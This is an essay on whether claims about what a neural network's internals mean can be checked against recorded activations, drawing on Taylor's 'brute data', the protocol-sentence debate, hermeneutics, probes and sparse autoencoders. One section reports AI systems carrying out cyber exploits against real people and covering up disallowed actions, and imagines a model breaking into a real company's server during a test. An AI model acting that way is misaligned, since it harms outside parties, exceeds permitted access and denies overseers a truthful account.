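# Can Claims About What a Neural Network's Internals Mean Be Checked Against Brute Data?

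## What a claim about a network's internals says

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Researchers can record every number a network computes, but the findings they publish are often about meaning. For example, they report that a neuron in an image classifier detects V-shapes, that a pattern in a language model stands for deception, or that a model knew someone was testing it.

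People arrive at a claim about what a network's internals mean by looking at the numbers, and at the texts or pictures that went with them, and deciding what they amount to. Philosophers of the social sciences were arguing about a similar situation long before there were language models. One side wanted science to rest on *brute data*, which Charles Taylor defined in 1971 as data whose validity nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation of them. Taylor doubted that such data would be enough for a science of human action, because an interpretation of what people do seems to be supported only by other interpretations. Philosophers call this predicament the hermeneutic circle. Whether claims about networks are in the same position depends on their exact content, which takes some vocabulary to describe.

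### Weights and activations

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it, using small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and constant 0.5 that receives 2 and 1 computes 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. The number a neuron produces on a given input, here 5.5, is its *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

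A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, a series of layers then updates these lists. Each layer has attention modules, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons that transforms the list at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the list at any layer as the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier attention modules and neuron blocks. This description leaves out some rescaling steps to keep the sum simple. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the last of these lists.

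Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs improve. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this procedure and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. So there is usually nobody to ask what a neuron in a language model is for, whereas a car manufacturer can explain the purpose of a part in its engine.

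### Neurons, directions and features

Researchers first hoped that each neuron would track one thing, and some neurons seemed to. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers in the mid-2010s examined the neurons of an older type of language model by hand and found ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they activate strongly on several things that people see as unrelated. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an account for outsiders, describes the hope of finding a neuron that fires whenever the AI is thinking about cats, and reports that researchers quickly learned there was nothing like it.

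The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more items than it has neurons by spreading each item over many neurons and letting the items overlap. In that case, the thing to examine is a *direction*, a fixed recipe for combining many activations into one number. Suppose three neurons have activations 4, 2 and 1, and the recipe is "half of the first, none of the second, minus the third". The result is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and this number varies from input to input, as a neuron's activation does. A single neuron is the special case where the recipe ignores all the others.

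Researchers still disagree about how much mixing there is. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons were polysemantic even though there were enough to represent each feature separately. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates, from preliminary audits of the openly available language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, counted separately) have one main function, often with smaller related ones. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important update that some readers have oversold. The 90% figure depends on judgment, because a person or program must decide that the inputs with high activations have something in common before counting a neuron as having one main function.

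Here, a *feature* is a neuron, a direction or some other internal pattern that researchers treat as standing for one thing. Its *description* is the words they attach to it, such as "V-shapes". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the component inside the model and sometimes for the property of the input that the component is supposed to stand for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* and what it stands for the *content*. The confusion matters because someone who says "we found the deception feature" may have shown only that there is a vehicle, and be guessing that its content is deception.

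### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers can start with a concept or with the network's activations. If they start with a concept, the standard tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. For example, they might label a thousand sentences true or false without using the network, run the sentences through it, record the activations at some layer, and fit weights that produce high numbers for the true sentences and low numbers for the false ones. If the weights also work on sentences held back from the fitting, the activations contain information that predicts the label.

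A *sparse autoencoder* starts with no concept given. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large learned dictionary of directions. For any one input, it gives nearly all the directions a strength of zero. The few others, multiplied by their strengths and added up, should come close to the original activations. These dictionaries can contain millions of directions, and the directions are unlabeled. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work that follows such a decomposition into describing the components and then validating the descriptions, and they note that the describing step can be called "interpretation".

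In an *intervention*, researchers deliberately change an internal value and see what happens to the output. They might set a neuron to zero, copy in the value it had on a different text, or add a multiple of some direction to the running total. For example, researchers have steered language models towards or away from refusing requests by adding or removing a single direction. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction is not necessarily the only or complete way the model encodes refusal.

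### An invented neuron

In this invented example, researchers study a neuron in the ninth layer of a small language model. They run six short texts through the model and record the neuron's activation at the last word of each.

| Text | Activation at the last word |
|---|---|
| The ticket costs 40 dollars | 7.2 |
| The rent went up to 900 euros | 6.5 |
| She bought the coat for four pounds | 5.9 |
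| The baby weighed eight pounds | 3.1 |
| The rope measures 40 metres | 0.2 |
| He thanked the driver | 0.0 |

"On the text about the ticket, the value was 7.2" is a *value claim*, which means a claim that a given activation had a given value on a given input. Someone who doubts it can run the same weights on the same text again. The claim applies only to that text, and it doesn't contain the word "price".

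"The neuron is high on texts that state a price and low on texts that do not" is a *regularity claim*, a claim that activations go together with some property of the inputs. It is true of the six texts. The average activation is 6.5 for the three that state a price and 1.1 for the other three, and any cut-off between 3.1 and 5.9 separates the two groups perfectly. The regularity claim goes beyond the value claim in two ways. It generalizes from these six texts to texts in general, and more texts can support or undermine that generalization. It also relies on somebody's decision about how to sort the texts, in this case that rent is a price and a baby's weight of eight pounds is not.

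We can also sort the same texts by whether they end in a word that can name a currency. The text about the baby then moves to the other group, because "pounds" can be money. The averages become 5.7 and 0.1, and any cut-off between 0.2 and 3.1 again separates the groups perfectly. Both patterns hold for the same six numbers. More texts might fit one pattern but not the other, and researchers commonly score a description by how well it predicts activations on texts its author has not seen. But those texts also have to be sorted. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about the word "bank", since a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether the concept of a financial institution is present.

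A *causal claim* is a claim that changing an internal value changes the output in a stated way, such as "Setting the neuron to zero makes the model less likely to write 'dollars'." Suppose researchers give the model "The ticket costs 40" and hold the neuron at zero, and the probability of "dollars" as the next word drops from 0.61 to 0.22. They then give it "The rope measures 40" and hold the neuron at 7.2, and the probability of "dollars" rises from 0.01 to 0.18. These results rule out the possibility that the neuron only tracks the topic without affecting what the model writes. They do little to settle whether the neuron represents prices or currency words, because we would expect these changes in either case. Much also depends on how the researchers word the result. "The probability of the word 'dollars' fell" describes one number in the output, while "The model talks less about prices"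 covers many possible outputs, and someone also has to decide which of those are about prices.

"This neuron represents prices" is a *meaning claim*, a claim that an internal pattern represents, stands for or is about something. Meaning claims make it possible to call an activation a mistake. The neuron's activation of 3.1 on the text about the baby is a small mistake if the neuron represents prices, since a weight has been partly taken for a sum of money, but not if it represents words that can name a currency. The value, regularity and causal claims give the word "mistake" no sense, because they contain only activations, properties of texts and changes in probability, and an activation of 3.1 is simply what the network's weights produce.

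### From "blue" to belief

Researchers do move from regularity and causal claims to meaning claims, often in a single sentence. Barez and colleagues illustrate how to interpret a neuron with an example whose activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Manipulating the neuron shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. From this, they write, "we can conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue". They draw what looks like a meaning claim from a regularity claim and a causal claim, both of which rest on recorded values.

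Whether the conclusion about blue goes beyond its premises depends on what "corresponds to" means. Their own definition of a feature requires only that its activation be predictive of a concept's presence or expression, and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, the conclusion just restates the premises in fewer words. Philosophers usually require more. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as a component whose *function* is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive *appropriate* behaviour. Both italicised words imply a standard that the component can fail to meet. Theories of content differ on what sets that standard. The candidates include a pattern's relation to the inputs, to the outputs, to the training examples and to other patterns in the network.

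Williams and colleagues also describe a real case in which the difference mattered. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to classify sentences as true or false, and the probes did so with useful accuracy. Their paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that existing probes generalised badly to new kinds of sentences. They also argued that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it in ways that suit what the belief is about. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to test for such use. Their work strengthened the regularity claim and added a causal one. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for when a representation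 counts as a belief, which it can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Experimenters can test a model against criteria like these, but choosing the criteria required a philosophical argument.

### What a model was "thinking"

Checking claims about a network's internals matters more now that AI companies have begun to use interpretability to find out why their models misbehaved. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had mainly aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) had described a similar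 turn away from full reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what they do. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, so someone must now investigate the causes and explain them to the public. Lindsey writes that these investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". Lindsey puts "thinking" in quotation marks, but Anthropic is less guarded elsewhere. It introduces one of its studies by saying that models "talk in words but think in numbers", and presents the method as translating Claude's thoughts into text.

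A finding about what a model was thinking is a meaning claim, and the right response to a failure can depend on it. Suppose a model broke into a real company's server during a test. If it thought the server was part of the exercise, a clearer test environment might be enough to prevent a repeat. If it recognised the server as real and went ahead, the fault lies somewhere in its training. Investigators would have one set of activations and would have to decide which account it supports.

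The first remaining question is which of the four kinds of claim (value, regularity, causal and meaning) someone can check without relying on a further *reading*, an interpretation of what something means that another interpreter could dispute. The second is whether a meaning claim about a pattern is ever established once every value, regularity and causal claim about that pattern has passed its checks. For the invented neuron, the second question is whether enough recording, sorting and overwriting could show that it represents prices and not currency words, or whether somebody eventually has to decide.

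## Brute data and its critics

### What empiricists wanted from brute data

People who disagree about what the invented neuron represents can still agree that its activation on the text about the ticket was 7.2. Empiricist philosophers hoped to build all knowledge on agreement of this kind. Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, requires that no rival interpretation can challenge brute data and that no further reasoning can establish or undermine their credibility.

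On Taylor's account, empiricists wanted brute data because a reading that rests only on other readings will never convince someone who reads those differently too. They tried to rebuild knowledge from units of information that contain no judgment, such as the bare impression of a red patch. Induction could then extend this knowledge without adding interpretation, because if two occurrences can each be recorded without interpretation, so can the fact that they occurred together. The logical empiricists, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s centred on Vienna and Berlin, added logic and mathematics to induction, since these also seemed safe from rival readings. They treated any part of a theory's meaning that was not firmly tied to brute data as outside the logic of verification.

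A regularity claim about a neuron, such as that its activation was high when the text stated a price, has the form these empiricists had in mind. On their account, the claim is as secure as the two records it combines, so any weakness is in the record that the text stated a price.

The logical empiricists also had political reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), they were arguing against the Nazi idea that Jews and "Aryans" think so differently that Einstein's physics was unfit for German students. They answered that observations anyone can check should decide a theory's merits, whatever the ethnicity of the people who proposed it.

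Brute data differ from the "brute facts" that Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle wrote about. Searle contrasts brute facts with institutional facts, which hold only because certain institutions exist. It is a brute fact that a woman drew a cross on a slip of paper, and an institutional fact that she voted Liberal. Taylor points out in a footnote that her vote for the Liberals can still be a brute datum in his sense, because in a country with elections nobody can seriously dispute it by interpreting the cross differently. He thinks we can't easily describe the institution of voting itself in terms of brute data. So a brute datum can depend on a great deal of background, as long as nobody is questioning that background.

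### Four objections and their replies

In the early 1930s, members of the Vienna Circle argued about *protocol sentences*, the sentences that record observations and against which scientists test theories. Rudolf Carnap at first held that protocol sentences describe what is immediately given in experience and need no confirmation. Otto Neurath objected that a protocol is an ordinary sentence about a person, a place and a time. If Otto records that he saw a table in the room at 3:15, but everything else suggests that the room was empty, scientists may discard the record. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never put it into dry dock.

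Moritz Schlick answered that if sentences only have to agree with one another, a consistent fairy tale is as acceptable as physics. He looked for certainty in momentary observations such as "here now blue", which a person cannot understand without also seeing that they are true. But this certainty ends with the experience. Once the observer writes the sentence down, a lapse of memory or a slip of the pen can make it false, so scientific records cannot have the certainty Schlick wanted. Neurath's position is also less permissive than Schlick feared, because scientists who may reject any record still need a reason to reject a particular one. Carl Hempel, who belonged to the same movement, later proposed that observation sentences report public facts, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial, which is similar to a logged activation.

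Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea of a foundation more generally in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Empiricists wanted something *given* in experience that would presuppose no other knowledge and would also supply reasons for other beliefs. Sellars argued that nothing can do both. A bare sensation presupposes no knowledge, but it asserts nothing, so it can't be a reason for anything. The judgment "this tie is green" can be a reason, but the person making it has to know how colours look in ordinary light and how shop lighting changes them. Sellars still accepted that a trained observer can look at the tie and say "green" without inferring it from anything, but he held that the report's authority depends on other knowledge.

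Norwood Hanson and Thomas Kuhn based their arguments on how people see. Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, meaning that what someone already knows shapes what they observe. Kuhn cited an experiment in which people glimpsed trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and reported normal ones. They described the cards correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn inferred that scientists with rival theories may see different things in the same experiment. For example, Joseph Priestley thought that a burning candle gives off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier thought that it takes up oxygen.

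The historical record suggests that theory does influence observation, but only to a limited extent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Priestley and Lavoisier reported similar times for how long candles burned and mice survived in closed jars. Priestley also taught Lavoisier a test in which water rises in a tube, and Lavoisier went on reporting the same water levels after he had changed his mind about what they measured. In another case, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements gave off particles, which observers detected by watching for faint flashes on a screen. James Chadwick visited the laboratory that reported more flashes and, without telling the observers, sometimes arranged the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at almost the same rate, and both sides then rejected the observers' data. *Theory Laden*, a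 review of evidence from psychology and the history of science, concludes that theory strongly affects perception only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or when the judgment is difficult. Those conditions don't apply to reading a number from a file, but they can all apply to deciding whether a paragraph is deceptive.

In 1906, Pierre Duhem raised an objection that would hold even if everyone saw the same things. He argued that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone. Physicists derive the prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. Likewise, if a probe for truth fails on new sentences, the model may not encode truth at all, but the researchers may instead have chosen the wrong layer, labelled some sentences badly, or needed a more complicated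 classifier.

One reply is to change a doubtful assumption and see whether the result changes. The philosopher Ronald Laymon showed that this works for the Michelson–Morley experiments, which looked for the effect of the Earth's motion on light. It was controversial whether the arms of the apparatus contract as they move, but the predicted result was the same for practical purposes whether or not the experimenters assumed contraction when calculating the arms' length. Duhem was right that the assumption belonged to the group, but the experimenters didn't have to settle it to make this prediction.

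### Weaker notions, and a relative one

Some critics replaced the idea of a foundation beyond doubt with more modest notions. Karl Popper argued in 1934 that scientists test theories against *basic statements*, which say that an observable event happened at a certain place and time. Scientists accept a basic statement by agreement, and anyone who doubts it can test it further. He compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp until they are firm enough to carry the structure for now. W. V. Quine defined an *observation sentence* as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when their senses receive the same stimulation. "It is raining" comes close to qualifying, while "He is a bachelor" does not, because the verdict depends on what each speaker knows about the man.

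*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward 1988) distinguishes *data*, the individual records, from *phenomena*, the stable facts that scientists infer from data and that theories explain. For example, lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but no one observes this in a single thermometer reading. Repeated readings scatter because the sample is slightly impure or the observer notices the melting a moment late. Under certain assumptions about these errors, the average is a good estimate of the melting point, even if no single reading equals it. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why the fourth reading was slightly high. Bogen and Woodward conclude that the long dispute about what observers "really see" concentrated on the wrong question, and that the step from data to phenomena, which is a matter of statistics and sources of error, needs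 investigating instead.

These notions and the historical cases suggest a relative version of Taylor's definition. Data are brute *relative to a dispute* if no party to that dispute contests them. The water levels were brute relative to the dispute about phlogiston, although they depended on assumptions about tubes and gases that both chemists shared. Taylor allows something similar when he writes that, if we accept an institution such as voting without questioning it further, we can treat the fact that someone voted Liberal as a brute datum. Data that are brute in this relative sense are not certain, since all the parties may share the same mistake, and they can become contested in a later dispute.

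### Are activations brute data?

Recorded activations fit Taylor's original notion of brute data about as well as any data in science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that other sciences may be limited by their measuring tools, whereas observations of networks are "exactly precise" and experiments on them perfectly reproducible. In practice, the last decimal places can differ between machines, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment if a company keeps the network's weights private. Neither problem leaves a recorded value, such as 7.2, open to rival readings.

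Taylor thought that computing had given the empiricist ideal its clearest modern form. He describes theories that model intelligence as operations on "machine-recognizable input", and he cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued that a procedure no longer requires intuition or interpretation if a machine can carry it out. Computing an activation meets this standard completely. However, the standard applies only to carrying out a procedure, not to the reasons for choosing it over another.

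Activations do less well on Taylor's second condition. The recording software may have a bug, or may save the value before a rescaling step when the researcher thinks it was saved after. Someone who studies the code can then undermine the claim that the neuron's activation was 7.2. This is an ordinary factual error, which researchers can correct without discussing what the neuron means. Still, the possibility of such errors makes recorded activations more like Neurath's protocols than like Schlick's moments of certainty.

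A more serious difficulty is that nobody publishes all the activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that measurement choices are never neutral and that the choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature or a larger structure) is itself a hypothesis. The table for the invented neuron depends on three such choices: studying a single neuron rather than a direction spread across many, writing those six texts, and recording the activation at the last word. Suppose the neuron also reached 6.0 at the number "40" in "The rope measures 40 metres", before the model had read "metres". A researcher who summarised each text by its highest activation would then group the rope with the prices. The last-word and highest-activation summaries would both be exact, but they would suggest different descriptions of the neuron.

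Repeated measurements of lead's melting point scatter around the true value because of errors, and averaging reduces the effect of those errors. A network's activations have no measurement error of this kind. The neuron's activation on the text about the baby is 3.1 on every run, so a researcher who calls it noise has already decided what the neuron is for. Physicists are also tempted to dismiss data that do not fit their expectations. In 1912 Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his data for one oil drop, then calculated an electron charge that did not fit his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the data or explained why he had left them out.

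#### The assumptions in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has some of these choices built into it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states the autoencoder's task mathematically. Given a list *x* of *m* activations, the method searches for a dictionary *D* of *n* directions, each a list of *m* numbers, and a list *r* of *n* strengths, one for each direction. *r* should have as few non-zero entries as possible while the error ‖*Dr* − *x*‖, the distance between the rebuilt and original activations, stays small.

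Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations on some text are 2 and 2. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds them from two items, each with strength 2. A dictionary that also contains (1, 1) can rebuild them from that one item, with strength 2. Both descriptions have zero error, so the activations give no reason to choose one over the other. A method that selects for sparsity will choose the second because it uses fewer items.

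Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders as their example of theory-laden observation. Users of the method don't specify a concept in advance, but they do accept that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (they combine by addition). If a network stored the days of the week as positions around a circle, the method might split that one structure into several separate items. More detailed design choices add further assumptions. One common design keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, so its users also accept the conjecture that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important.

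An instrument built on assumptions can still produce useful evidence. The philosopher James Woodward suggests asking whether the assumptions guarantee the result. He discusses Millikan, who assumed that electric charge comes in equal units and then measured the unit, but could have found no single stable value. Whether a sparse autoencoder passes this test depends on the conclusion being drawn. Its training rewards sparse descriptions, so their sparseness is poor evidence that the network works with sparse features. But the assumptions don't guarantee that these descriptions will reconstruct the network's activations accurately, and a large error would count against the assumptions.

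The strength of a dictionary item on a given text can also be measured as exactly and repeatably as a neuron's activation. But Hu and colleagues note that these decompositions are not unique, and that sparse autoencoders trained independently on the same network can learn different features. Two researchers who use the same dictionary can treat an item's strength as brute data in their dispute, but a third who has trained another dictionary may accept their arithmetic and still deny that the item exists.

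#### What the relative notion covers

Activations can count as brute data under the relative notion, and so can some of the labels attached to texts. In the dispute over whether the invented neuron represents prices or currency words, both parties accept the six activations. They also agree on how to sort the texts under each description, so the activations and the sorting are both brute relative to their dispute. They can write new texts that both would sort in the same way, and check whether the neuron's activations on those texts support each description.

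A dispute about deception is harder, because the parties may sort the texts differently. One researcher counts a character's lie in a short story as deception, and another says that the model was only writing fiction. A third thinks that leaving out an awkward fact is deceptive only if the reader was relying on it. If the feature is strongly active on the story and weakly active on the omission, they will disagree about whether this supports the description "deception", even though they all have the same activation values. So the relative notion covers value claims in nearly every dispute, but it covers a regularity claim only where people agree on how to apply the word. People usually agree most easily on words like "dollars" and least easily on the words that matter most to AI safety.

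A dispute may continue even when researchers fully agree on the data and how to sort it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers can accept the same data and statistical tests but interpret them differently because they hold different theories.

### Complete data about a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether enough data would make such differences disappear, using a system that engineers already understand. They applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections. The simulation gave the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong,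 Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others, and some mattered for just one. A neuroscientist with such a finding might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". They call this grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need while it was starting and another did not.

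Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They found a few whose activity was strongly related to it, but knew from the chip's design that the five they plotted had no direct connection with that brightness. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but Jonas and Kording did not think they led to any important insight into how the chip processes information.

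In the terms used for networks, the value claims were exact, the regularity claims held for the recorded activity, and the causal claim "without this transistor, Donkey Kong does not start" was true. The mistake would have been in the description. Recording more of the same three games would not have exposed it, though running other programs might have.

Jonas and Kording do not rule out that some method could succeed. They recorded only the start of each game and suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains. They knew that "Donkey Kong transistor" was a bad description because engineers designed the 6502 and can say what each part is for. A researcher who finds a "deception neuron" in a language model normally has no design to check that label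 against.

### Keeping to correlations

Researchers could respond by publishing only what they can verify and leaving out the descriptions. Political scientists had adopted a similar policy by the time Taylor wrote. Yanow (2023), in *Revisiting Charles Taylor's 1971 "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man"*, reports that behaviouralism was then nearly dominant in the discipline, and that editors reprinted Taylor's attack on it in seven collections between 1973 and 2003.

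According to Taylor, the behaviouralists began with acts that nobody could identify wrongly, such as sending tanks into the streets or voting for a motion by raising a hand at the right moment in a meeting. But a person who votes for a motion may also be saving the honour of the party or defending free speech, and political scientists can hardly ignore such meanings, so the behaviouralists used surveys to study them. A survey can record that a respondent ticked "agree" beside a sentence saying that a policy defends free speech, without settling whether it does, which is open to endless dispute.

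Critics objected that the researchers needed their own understanding of people's values to write the questionnaire, and that others could challenge this understanding. The behaviouralists replied by separating discovery from verification. In their view, the hunch behind a question may be wrong, but science verifies only correlations, for example that politically active people are more likely to agree with certain statements thought to express the political system's values. They argued that this correlation holds whether or not the statements express those values, so science never has to decide between rival interpretations.

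An interpretability researcher could write in the same way. The researcher would report that direction 812 was high on texts that at least four out of five raters had marked "deceptive", and that removing it made such texts rarer in the model's output. These two findings would replace the claim "we found the deception feature". The raters' marks would serve as the survey answers. "Deceptive" would stay in quotation marks because it was the raters' word, and readers who disagreed with the raters could still accept the result.

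This policy would be enough for some purposes. A company that uses direction 812 as an alarm can count how often the alarm goes off before harmful outputs and how often no harmful output follows, without deciding what the direction represents. Under the policy, Azaria and Mitchell also could not have inferred a model's "internal belief" from a working probe in their study of true and false sentences.

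Taylor's objection to the behaviouralists does not apply directly to neural networks. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the behaviouralists' data are brute, but objects that they miss meanings that belong to a shared practice rather than to any one person. Negotiation, for example, depends on participants seeing themselves as separate parties who are free to walk away. He cites accounts of traditional Japanese villages, where people highly valued unanimous decisions and had no place for this kind of bargaining. A survey of individual opinions would miss that difference, because it lies in what people's actions can count as in that society. Whether a network contains meanings that researchers could miss in this way is a separate question. If it doesn't, a list of correlations omits no such meanings.

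The policy still has practical drawbacks. Direction 812 may also be high on fiction, on texts about secrets and on texts that address the reader as "you". Each of these correlations is as well verified as the one with the raters' marks, and the list doesn't show which will hold in a situation nobody has tested. Companies want alarms largely for such situations. Somebody therefore has to judge which tested texts the new situation resembles, and in what respect.

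The investigators of the model that broke into a real company's server would face this problem too. They could report that its activations resembled its activations on texts that raters had marked "test environment". They could then make the test environment clearer and see whether the break-ins stopped. That result would be useful and wouldn't depend on any claim about the model's thoughts. But if someone asked whether the model had known the server was real, the investigators would have to decline to answer or go beyond the correlations.

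## The hermeneutic circle

The investigators would have to interpret the model's activations to say whether it knew the server was real, and defend that interpretation against people who read the activations differently. Scholars of the Bible, Roman law and Homer faced a similar task, and their work gave rise to hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. They ran into a difficulty that later writers called the hermeneutic circle. A reader needs the surrounding text to understand a word, but can understand that text only through its words.

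### From Schleiermacher to Gadamer

The philologist Friedrich Ast wrote in 1808 that readers find the spirit of the whole through the individual parts and grasp the parts through the whole. The Protestant theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher turned this into a principle for understanding any use of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, he thought an interpreter has to study both the language an author shares with others and the author's individual mind, and that each study informs the other. Schleiermacher called the circle only "apparent", since a reader can skim a text for a rough idea of the whole and correct that idea after studying the parts. He also thought this work never ends.

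Later in the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Dilthey wanted to show that history and the other human sciences produce real knowledge without copying the methods of physics. He found the same circle on larger scales. A historian uses the poet's life and the genre to interpret a poem, but knows both partly through poems like this one. Dilthey saw this as a difficulty of method, and he hoped that hermeneutics could still protect the validity of interpretation against "romantic caprice and skeptical subjectivity".

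In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger treated the circle as a feature of human existence and not just of scholarship. On his account, people don't first perceive bare objects and then interpret them. A carpenter takes something as a hammer because she is already busy with nails and boards, and any description she later gives of it starts from that involvement. Heidegger therefore did not regard the circle as a fault that a better method could remove. Mantzavinos, in *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, replies that such claims can serve as poetic descriptions of human nature but contain no argument for a critic to assess. At the least, the carpenter's involvement doesn't show how to choose between two readings of a disputed text.

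Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer brought the idea back to reading in *Truth and Method* (1960). On his account, a reader guesses at the meaning of the whole as soon as the first sentences make some sense, and revises the guess while reading on. For example, someone may take a letter for a complaint until the third paragraph shows it is a joke. Gadamer called these starting assumptions "prejudices", meaning judgments made in advance, and thought no reader can do without them.

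Grondin (2016), in *What is the hermeneutical circle?*, accordingly distinguishes the older circle of whole and parts from the idea that people always interpret from presuppositions. The word "circle" fits Gadamer's account badly, because the reader of the letter doesn't end up with the assumption she started from. Bisschop (2021), in *The Epistemology of Textual Interpretation*, thinks "spiral" would be more accurate but that the established name will probably stay.

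### Taylor's argument

Taylor was less concerned with how readers arrive at an interpretation than with what they can say to someone who rejects it. *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* states the circle in two forms, which we can set out as a series of premises. Here is the form about parts and wholes:

1. A reading of a text or an action succeeds if it makes sense of what was puzzling.
2. Whether it makes sense of the whole depends on what the parts mean.
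3. What a part means depends on the other parts, and ultimately on the whole.
4. So the only grounds for a reading are other readings.

The other form concerns an interlocutor, a person whom the interpreter is trying to convince:

5. The interlocutor may deny that the reading makes sense of the text.
6. The interpreter can reply only with readings of other passages, which the interlocutor may also reject.
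7. Unless the two share an understanding of the language at some point, the interpreter has no further argument to give.
8. An interpreter who can't convince a stubborn interlocutor has no better way to remove his own doubts.

Taylor applies the argument to behaviour as well as texts. Hiding out of shame is different from hiding from an armed pursuer, and an observer has to know about the shame to tell them apart. To recognise the feeling as shame, the observer has to see the situation as shameful, and a situation counts as shameful because of the feeling it provokes. Someone from a culture without shame could not learn what it is from definitions, because each definition would use another of these related words.

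Philosophers have tried to escape the hermeneutic circle in two ways. Rationalists hoped for an understanding so clear that nobody who had it could doubt it. Taylor sees the high point of this hope in Hegel, who thought that a person who fully understood the whole would also see why it could not have been otherwise. Empiricists tried to avoid interpretation by building on brute data. Taylor follows neither group, and suggests that perhaps the only sane response is to accept that the uncertainty is permanent. He adds that even calling it "uncertainty" sets such a strict standard for certainty that the word "certainty" loses its use.

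Taylor concludes from this that, in the sciences that study people, further evidence cannot settle some disagreements between interpreters. Each side can then only ask the other for deeper insight. He says an interpreter will sometimes be justified in telling an opponent that the opponent's intuitions are at fault, but someone with a bad theory can say this just as easily. Taylor offers one way to tell the difference, which is that only people with the better theory can explain both their own position and their opponents'. He concedes that this argument persuades only people who already hold the better theory.

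### How much a part depends on the whole

Ordinary reading seems less circular than premise 3 suggests. In a comment printed with Mantzavinos's chapter, David-Hillel Ruben points out that a reader of a contemporary novel understands each sentence from its words and their arrangement, each paragraph from its sentences, and so on up to the whole book. He allows that people may miss the point of a play by Brecht if they don't know the politics of its time. But they can still understand what every sentence in it literally means.

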